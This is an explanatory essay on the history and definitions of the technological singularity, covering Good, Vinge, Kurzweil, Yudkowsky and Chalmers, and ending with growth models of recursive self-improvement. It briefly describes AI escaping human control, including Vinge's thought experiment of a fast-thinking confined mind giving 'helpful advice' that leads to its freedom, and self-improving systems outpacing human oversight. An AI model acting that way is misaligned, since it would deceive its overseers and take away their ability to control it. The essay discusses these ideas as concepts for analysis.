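# The definition of the technological singularity and how the idea changed after GPT-style models

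## What the singularity meant before GPT-style models

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history that machine intelligence would bring about. Writers disagree about what the turning point is. Some define it as the moment when machines surpass people intellectually, and others as the start of a process in which machines design ever better machines. Still others define it as the point beyond which people can't foresee the future, or as a period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow. The idea took shape between 1958 and 2005 in an obituary, a technical paper, a magazine column, a conference talk and a popular book.

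The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* defines the mathematical term as a point where the graph of an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. The curve y = 1/x has one at x = 0. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where, in their models, the whole mass occupies a vanishingly small volume and the pull of gravity approaches infinity.

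### Basic terms

Human parity means that machines match human ability across intellectual tasks in general. A system at or near that level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary. Older writers use "human-level AI", "human equivalence" or "strong AI" for much the same thing. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

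A GPT-style model (GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI, an American AI company, released GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3, which could pick up many tasks from a few written examples, in 2020. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to the general public. The writers who founded the idea of the singularity instead expected engineers to copy the workings of the brain, computer networks to become intelligent by themselves, or people to wire themselves to computers.

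### From accelerating progress to the ultraintelligent machine

The earliest text usually cited in histories of the singularity is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician whose work ranged from quantum theory to computer design, had died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people know.

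Ulam records the idea only in that one sentence. It appears in a paragraph about how von Neumann judged the worth of science, just after his worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract research. Ulam does not date the conversation or separate von Neumann's words from his own. The passage does not mention machine intelligence, which is a little surprising because Ulam reports a few pages later that von Neumann had turned to electronic computing and, near the end of his life, to a theory of automata.

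"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, where it means an isolated point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. A single sentence isn't enough to tell whether the two mathematicians meant the phrase so strictly. But a page later Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and singularities block it. If Ulam had that link in mind, the remark was already about the limits of forecasting as well as about speed.

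I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that only equals the best person in every field does not meet this definition, and one as able as a typical person falls well short of it.

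Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity would also surpass its own designers at designing machines. Since this machine was the best they could build, it could design a better one than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The repeated step is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build better AI again. Whether the steps add up to an explosion depends on how much each round contributes to the next. Good did not work through the mathematics of this growth, but wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

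The definition is stricter than Good's argument requires. A machine that was better than every engineer at designing machines would start the same process even if it were worse than people at other tasks. A machine that only equalled its designers would be like adding another engineer to the team, or many if it were cheap to copy. That might speed up the work a lot, but Good's reasoning doesn't guarantee it.

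Many readers know Good's conclusion in a shortened form, such as the one in organism.earth's online collection of Good quotations, which includes only the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. The full sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Vinge (1993) kept when he quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good was still hopeful. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the twentieth century ended. This forecast, which proved wrong, relied on the expectation that people would come to understand the brain, and much of the paper develops a theory of how groups of nerve cells might store meaning and memory.

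### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, named the idea. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used "singularity" in this sense on a panel at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. He calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

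The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the central passage, in which Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His evidence came from writing science fiction, where the coming transition made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author setting a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

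Ten years later Vinge gave the idea its fullest statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He told the audience that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range he gave runs until 2030.

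Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman, which he called intelligence amplification. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. Only the first way is AI in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route. He defined the singularity by the outcome all four share, an intellect greater than any human one: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He thought von Neumann had still been speaking of normal progress. In Vinge's view, technology could keep accelerating without superhuman minds, but people would merely have more riches than they could absorb.

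In the talk, Vinge treated human parity as a step toward superhuman intelligence. He observed that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether a machine could ever equal a human, but that if one could, there was little doubt that someone would build more intelligent beings soon after. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned this step into a formal argument. Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human". He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equal to a human one but running far faster, perhaps a million times, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity,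 which a human-level mind would not gain from faster hardware alone.

Vinge did not always distinguish so carefully between human-level and superhuman intelligence. In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said the fundamental reason for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human. But in the same interview he recalled thinking in 1982 that the world would change greatly, and soon, once people had a "human-equivalent intelligence", which could be read as making human-level intelligence the singularity itself. He connected the two when he told the writer Kevin Kelly, whom Elon University quotes, that it is "only a small leap" from machines as smart as humans to machines smarter than any human, at which point the human era ends.

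The forecast depended on steady improvement in computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that this was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants had accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second group was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and the result would be a golden age but also an end of progress.

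### The prediction horizon

Vinge's 1983 column already contained a second idea, that the singularity is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people can no longer usefully foresee events. Discussions of this idea rely heavily on comparisons with black holes.

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary past which light cannot return, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within. The singularity lies at the centre. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that at this point the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge's column used the singularity for its comparison, but later writers mostly prefer the event horizon. The rules beyond a horizon might be ordinary, and the observer merely lacks information about what happens there, whereas at a singularity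 the rules themselves fail and more information would not help. Vinge's 1993 talk is closer to the second idea, since it describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge explained his choice of word most exactly in his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). In mathematics, he wrote, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable than what came before. His technological singularity therefore does not require a curve that rises to infinity.

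The clearest argument that greater intelligence is opaque to lesser intelligence, and not merely hard to predict like a volcano or an economy, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its dangers. Yudkowsky (2007) uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person must play chess at Deep Blue's level. A weaker player who could predict its move in every position could make those same moves and so play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that the player is weaker. The same reasoning applies to thought in general. Anyone who could foresee every plan and invention of a superhuman mind could also produce them, and would therefore have a superhuman mind too.

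On this view, human history so far differs from what would follow the singularity because the people who made plans and the people who tried to predict them had the same kind of brain. Vinge compared the change to the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds that could do this much faster still would put people where the lower animals stand in relation to humans.

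The strongest versions of this argument go too far. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can be very confident that it will win. If we know what a mind wants and that it is good at getting it, we can predict some results even when we don't know how it will achieve them. A contributor to an online debate, collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, made a related objection. Some creatures understand human behaviour very poorly, but they understand enough of what concerns them to survive, often at human expense. People might likewise understand a few simple things about posthuman minds without coming close to understanding their full thoughts.

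Vinge's wording also varied. In 1983 he called the transition "impenetrable". He described what lay beyond it as "completely unknowable" when he spoke to Kelly and "intrinsically unknowable" in the 2003 interview with Blaschke, but by 2005 as only "less knowable/predictable than before". This last version is the easiest to defend, but it makes unknowability a matter of degree. It therefore needs a threshold for how much less knowable the future must be before the word singularity applies, and Vinge never gave a figure.

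The horizon depends on the observer's intelligence. Someone with an improved mind would see further, so the same event could be a singularity for some people and not for others. The argument also doesn't support treating human parity as the turning point. A machine exactly as intelligent as a person would be about as predictable as a person, at least to someone who knew its aims as well as people know each other's. The Deep Blue reasoning applies only when the machine is smarter than its observers.

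### Kurzweil's calendar

Vinge considered the failure of prediction central to the singularity. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, built a theory, with dates, on the claim that technological progress as a whole is predictable, and became the best-known advocate of the singularity. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes the definition from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which describes the singularity as "a future period" in which change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge described the singularity as a point, whereas Kurzweil's definition calls it a period and does not mention machines.

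Kurzweil expects such a period because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use the tools of one stage of technology to make the tools of the next, so the pace of progress grows exponentially. In a Q&A for *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century's progress would take about twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first century's would take about 20,000. He says information technology improves faster still, with its price-performance doubling about every year, which means it grows a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. He concedes that nobody can predict which company or design will win, but he compares this to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

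Kurzweil based his dates on these curves. He estimated that a machine needs about ten quadrillion calculations per second to do the work of every region of the human brain, and expected that much computing to cost around $1,000 by 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, with effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that he expected both hardware and software to reach the human level by 2029. He also bet that by the same year a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

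In the questions and answers, Kurzweil predicts that machines will match and then far exceed human intelligence, and that tiny robots will work inside human bodies and brains until people and their technology merge. He calls this "just the precursor" to the singularity. Machine intelligence will then redesign itself in a cycle that gets faster and faster. He says the singularity will arrive in 2045, when technical progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He estimates that the machine intelligence people create that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

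AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, finds Kurzweil's choice of year hard to justify. If the singularity is a disruptive transformation of human capability, it is unclear why the events he expects in the early 2030s would not already cause one, or why anything in particular should happen when the ratio reaches a billion. This is a good objection because Kurzweil places everything on a smooth exponential curve, which has no special point. Its growth rate is the same everywhere, and the place where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph.

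The merger also changes who is left behind. Good expected machines to surpass human intelligence, and Vinge feared that the human era would end. Kurzweil expects people to become part of the new intelligence, with the machine portion of their minds predominating as they enter the 2030s, so only those who stay unenhanced would fall behind. He too compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, but he argues that people today can draw meaningful conclusions about life after the singularity, just as physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one.

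### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 people were using "singularity" in all of these senses, and Yudkowsky tried to separate them. He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before, and its strong claim is the full Deep Blue argument, which concludes that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion is the school of Good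 and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They would be predicting what far better minds will do, which the strong event horizon rules out. They would also be assuming that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong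 intelligence explosion. Both objections apply to Kurzweil's book, which describes a self-improving machine intelligence and gives a date for it decades ahead.

Yudkowsky also said that Vinge's event horizon is the original meaning, because Vinge coined the term. This is fair for the full phrase "technological singularity", but Ulam had used the word "singularity" in print twenty-five years earlier, in connection with accelerating technological progress.

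*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings in the literature, including the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of social organisation, a crisis of growing complexity, and the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sees three main groups, close to Yudkowsky's, and remarks that even Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of the meanings. The list also includes infinite progress in finite time, though he notes that few if any people find it plausible. He complains that the name "singularity" leads people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical because they assume that something must become infinite.

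Human parity is not among the nine meanings. Sandberg's paper treats it mainly as a narrow range of ability that machines would pass through quickly, and quotes Vinge's answer when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". Just before the GPT period, specialists still placed parity before the singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, defined the singularity as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Journalists used the term more loosely. A 2011 *New Yorker* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described the singularity as the moment when AI becomes "as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind", and human parity would meet that definition.

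| Author | Date | Defining event | Is human parity enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ulam, on a conversation with von Neumann | 1958 | Accelerating technology brings human affairs to a point where they cannot continue as before | Does not apply: the remark is not about machine intelligence |
| Good | 1965 | A machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, and an intelligence explosion follows | No |
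| Vinge | 1983 and 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence appears, and prediction fails | No, though he expected greater intelligence to follow soon after parity |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, in 2045 | No: parity comes in 2029, as part of the "precursor" |

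## The singularity as the point where machines match human ability

Many people now use "singularity" to mean the moment when machines match human ability, though Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all required more than that. A serious argument for the looser usage is that once machines reach that level, everything else these writers described might follow without another breakthrough.

### Why parity might be enough

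The argument from parity assumes only a machine that can do whatever people can do, whereas Good's argument starts with one that surpasses its designers. Since people can design machines, this machine can too. It should be able to take over its designers' work and keep improving machines at the same pace as they did.

The pace could also rise, because software has two advantages over human engineers. A company with one machine engineer can make as many copies as its computers can run, and can run every copy faster when better hardware arrives. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the second effect a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that machines at human parity take over the job. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as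 fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., never exceeds four years. In this calculation, speed becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, and no machine has to be cleverer than a person for this to happen. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process somewhere, though he doubts that human thought runs anywhere near the physical limit.

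The calculation assumes that engineers spend the whole two years thinking. They also have to build factories and make and test chips, and faster minds don't automatically shorten that work. If it took six months of each cycle, no doubling could take less than six months. Computers would then improve up to four times as fast as before, which is a big change but still ordinary exponential growth, so their speed would never become infinite.

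A human-level mind could be formidable if it thought fast enough. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who are no less clever than their prisoner but think a million times more slowly. The prisoner gets a year of thought for about every thirty seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

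Definitions differ on whether a human-level mind that runs faster than a human exceeds human level. Vinge counted it as weak superhumanity and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, so by his definition the mind is still at human level.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to make the case for a singularity precise enough that an opponent would have to name the step they reject. He uses three terms. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

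1. People will build AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are much more cautious timescales than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

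Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in one of 26 published commentaries on the paper, raised a problem with the second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, by extraordinary luck, anyone who asks how hard it is to produce will be living on one of them, so the fact that humans evolved is weaker evidence than it seems that the job is easy. Partly because of this problem, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

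The second premise is that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. This takes the argument beyond parity without relying on the machines to improve themselves. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't make their children geniuses by getting better at it. Brain simulation may have the same limit, because a more accurate copy of a person's brain would be no more intelligent than that person. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. GPT-style models are products of machine learning, so the premise fits them better than it fits the copied brains that many earlier writers had in mind.

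The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. The first AI+ system, AI1, is more intelligent than its creator, AI0, by some amount δ. If every system can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence eventually passes any level of intelligence, including superintelligence. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

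The thesis could fail if each gain in intelligence makes possible only a smaller one. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the gains never stop, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that such shrinking steps make the argument unsound. Chalmers replied that he had defined δ as a minimum step, so the steps in his proof cannot shrink. The reply is correct, but it does not show whether real systems could keep taking steps that large. Thorstad (2022) disputes growth assumptions of this sort in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the mechanism, but he thought a singularity was more likely to fail to happen because people or machines did not want to create successors, or actively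 stopped others from doing so.

This argument moves from the first premise, that machines will match human intelligence, to the conclusion that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion that leads from one to the other. In his reply to the commentaries, he says that science fiction dealing only with greater-than-human intelligence addresses "an important topic that falls short of a full singularity", so by his standard merely matching human intelligence falls further short.

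Chalmers points out that a system far below human level overall could set off the same sequence if it could improve itself or design better systems. He thought humans were the clearest case of a system with this ability, and was unsure whether any less intelligent system would have it.

### How "AGI" and "singularity" merged

The structure of the argument helps explain why people confuse its first step, machines matching human ability, with its conclusion, the singularity. Vinge observed that the first step was the disputed one. Critics such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle denied that a computer program could reproduce human thought. In practice, asking whether and when a singularity would come meant asking whether and when machines would match human ability.

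Short summaries compress the argument further. Müller, a philosopher of technology, writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a human-level system can itself develop superintelligent ones, which quickly improve themselves. He places the singularity at the sharp turn of events after superintelligence arrives. The summary leaves out Chalmers's extension premise, in which human engineers do the improving, so human-level AI appears to start the process by itself.

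Definitions written for a general audience mostly get the order right, with human-level AI coming before the singularity, but they blur the boundary between the two. TechTarget's *What is singularity in technology and AI* describes a singularity as AI transcending human intelligence, yet it presents the arrival of human-level AI as the first stage of the "intelligence explosion", which extends the singularity to include parity. *What is the technological singularity*, an explainer for IBM (Mucci, 2024), requires machines that "not only match but substantially exceed human intelligence", but it also describes AGI as aiming to "match and surpass" human abilities, so its description of AGI goes beyond parity.

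Others don't distinguish between AGI and the singularity. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, uses "AGI/singularity" as a single term in its collection of forecasts. This shows only how people use the words, not when either event might happen. A July 2026 blog post, *What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026), complains that people use "singularity" as a synonym for AGI, for superintelligence and for "the day AI gets really good". According to its closing note, an AI system wrote the prose from a human's outline, so the post is only weak evidence of current usage.

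The merger can shift a forecast by many years. Anyone who reads "AGI/singularity" as one event will move Kurzweil's singularity from 2045 to 2029.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, a 2024 book that discusses GPT-4, Kurzweil still distinguishes the singularity from the point where machines match human ability. He defines it as the event in which people merge with AI by extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud, which he expects around 2045. In an earlier calculation, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, he predicted that by the early 2030s industry would produce new computing power each year roughly equal to the capacity of all living human brains. He said even this would not be a singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

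### Whether parity was the original meaning

The early texts don't support the claim some people make that the singularity originally meant human parity and that later writers inflated it. Ulam's sentence of 1958 does not mention machine intelligence, and Turing already expected machines to surpass humans in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as writing that year that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

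Among early texts, Good's 1962 piece in the collection *The Scientist Speculates* comes closest to the claim. It appeared three years before his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and with a little more they could reach "the level of the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science".

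The machine in this story learns as a human child does, and it sets off the explosion without first surpassing every human at everything. This comes close to saying that matching human ability is enough to trigger the explosion. But Good chose Newton rather than a typical child as his example, and added "and better". He also used the word "explosive" for what happens after the machine starts designing. By 1965 he had raised the requirement to a machine that far surpasses everyone. Someone could also cite Vinge's 2001 remark about a "human-equivalent intelligence" in support of the claim, but the rest of that interview undercuts this reading.

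Early writers treated human-level machines as the cause of the singularity or the last stage before it. Using "singularity" to mean human-level AI leaves out what was supposed to follow, along with the assumptions that connect the two. Someone can expect AGI but reject the singularity because they think returns to intelligence diminish quickly, or because they expect governments to stop research at human level. If the two terms mean the same thing, that person cannot state their view without seeming to contradict themselves.

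### One threshold and many abilities

A definition based on parity also needs a way to tell when machines have reached it. This was a smaller problem when people expected engineers to copy the brain. A working copy of a person would have all of that person's abilities at once, so the date it first ran would be the date of parity. GPT-style models acquire their abilities through training, and nothing guarantees that they will all reach human level together. A model can be far above most people at one task and far below them at another.

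Chalmers anticipated the difficulty in 2010. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which many psychologists explain by a single factor of general intelligence, but he noted that these correlations might not hold in artificial systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The published paper defines all three, but the definitions still depend on a single scale of intelligence that fits both humans and machines. Müller similarly criticizes Kurzweil and Bostrom for seeming to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, so that any two agents can be ranked.

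Definitions of parity also differ in which humans a machine must match. Chalmers's "AI" has to equal an average human. TechTarget requires a machine that can do anything a human can do, and Magnus requires one as good as a human expert in every cognitive role. A system could meet Chalmers's standard long before the other two.

Two honest observers can end up far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers test a series of models on five kinds of task, and a competent human worker would score 100 on each.

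| Task | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written examinations | 90 | 130 | 160 | 180 |
| Short programming tasks | 70 | 110 | 150 | 190 |
| Translation | 105 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Projects lasting a week | 10 | 40 | 80 | 115 |
| Learning a new job from experience | 15 | 30 | 60 | 105 |

The first observer tests the models on examinations, programming and translation, and announces parity in year 3, when all three scores pass 100. The second uses all five tasks and announces parity in year 7. Their dates differ by four years even though they agree on every score. If the second observer averaged the five scores instead of requiring 100 on each, parity would come in year 5, when the average is 116. The average also depends on how the researchers scale each test, since nobody can say how 160 on an examination makes up for 60 at learning a job.

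A defender of the definition could reply that most useful words have vague boundaries. People can usefully distinguish children from adults, for example, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. This reply is fair if machines pass through the range of human ability quickly, as Vinge and many others expected, because a few months of doubt would hardly matter if superintelligence came a year later. The reply is weaker if machines take many years to cross that range, because throughout those years people could equally reasonably say that the singularity has happened or that it is still some way off.

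Under the strictest standard, the model achieves parity in year 7, when its weakest score reaches 100. By then it is far above human level at examinations and programming, so full parity never means being only as clever as a person. Kurzweil made this point about the Turing test in a talk. COSM's account, *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045*, quotes him as saying that once machines pass the test they "will have capability way beyond that of humans". If he is right, the stage of equal intelligence that separates AI from AI+ in Chalmers's argument may hardly exist for machines of this kind.

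Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It requires a capacity, which he calls G, that lets systems with more of it create systems with proportionately more. His example is programming ability. If each generation multiplies G by at least 1.1, G grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. Other capacities also grow explosively, but only if they depend on G or if systems with more G can build systems that have them. Chalmers thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

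In this version, the singularity depends on when machines become good enough at designing their successors, regardless of their other abilities. In the invented table, that could happen in year 3 if the work involved only short programming tasks. If it also required week-long projects and learning from experience, that could not happen until year 7.

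## The singularity as runaway self-improvement

Good's 1965 argument supports another definition, in which the singularity is the point where AI systems improve AI so quickly that people lose control of the process. This definition doesn't require scoring machines against humans. Later writers turned Good's argument into equations. Progress merely continues in some of them and reaches infinity at a definite date in others.

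### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do part of its AI research. The system helps discover something useful, such as a training method that needs less computing power or a better chip design, and engineers use the discovery to build a new system. The new system is better at research than the old one, or faster or cheaper to run, so the company gets more research out of it and makes the next discovery sooner than it otherwise would.

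The loop can also slow down, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and each further improvement then takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on whether the systems get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

Writers disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term to everything from research that people still do almost entirely themselves to fully automated research, and he includes loops that soon fizzle out. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 reserves the term for full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) point out that some definitions are broad enough to fit almost any technology in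 history. Under those definitions, a blacksmith using a hammer to forge a better hammer would count. Ord's broad definition is still useful for following the loop from its first rounds, as long as readers don't take the term as evidence of an explosion.

### Three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the ability of the best AI system on some scale, and t for time in years. A common model of the loop is

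dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast A is rising at a given moment. On the right, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly current ability feeds back into further progress.

When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of progress. Ability can keep rising forever, but its percentage growth rate falls. With r = 1/2, for example, A grows roughly as the square of time. When r equals 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A rises by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth, A = A0 e^(kt), where A0 is the starting value. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

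To find that date, put everything that contains A on one side, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting value A0 at time zero:

A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) − (r−1)kt

Since r is above 1, the exponent 1−r is negative, so the left side shrinks towards zero as A grows without limit. The right side falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at the blow-up date:

t* = A0^(1−r) / ((r−1)k)

If a system starts at A0 = 1, with k = 0.5 per year and r = 2, then A = 1/(1 − 0.5t), which grows without bound as t approaches two years. The table compares this case with an exponential with the same k and a slower curve with r = 0.5.

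| Years from the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | unbounded |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | no value |

In the last column, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The exponential takes about 1.4 years for every doubling. After one year the two curves are still fairly close, although the one in the last column is already halfway through the two years it takes to become infinite.

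The date also depends heavily on r when r is close to 1. With the same A0 and k, A reaches infinity in 20 years if r is 1.1, in 200 years if r is 1.01, and never if r is 0.99. Ord warns that the available measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy, so if the true value of r is close to 1, it will be extremely hard to tell from data whether it is above or below 1.

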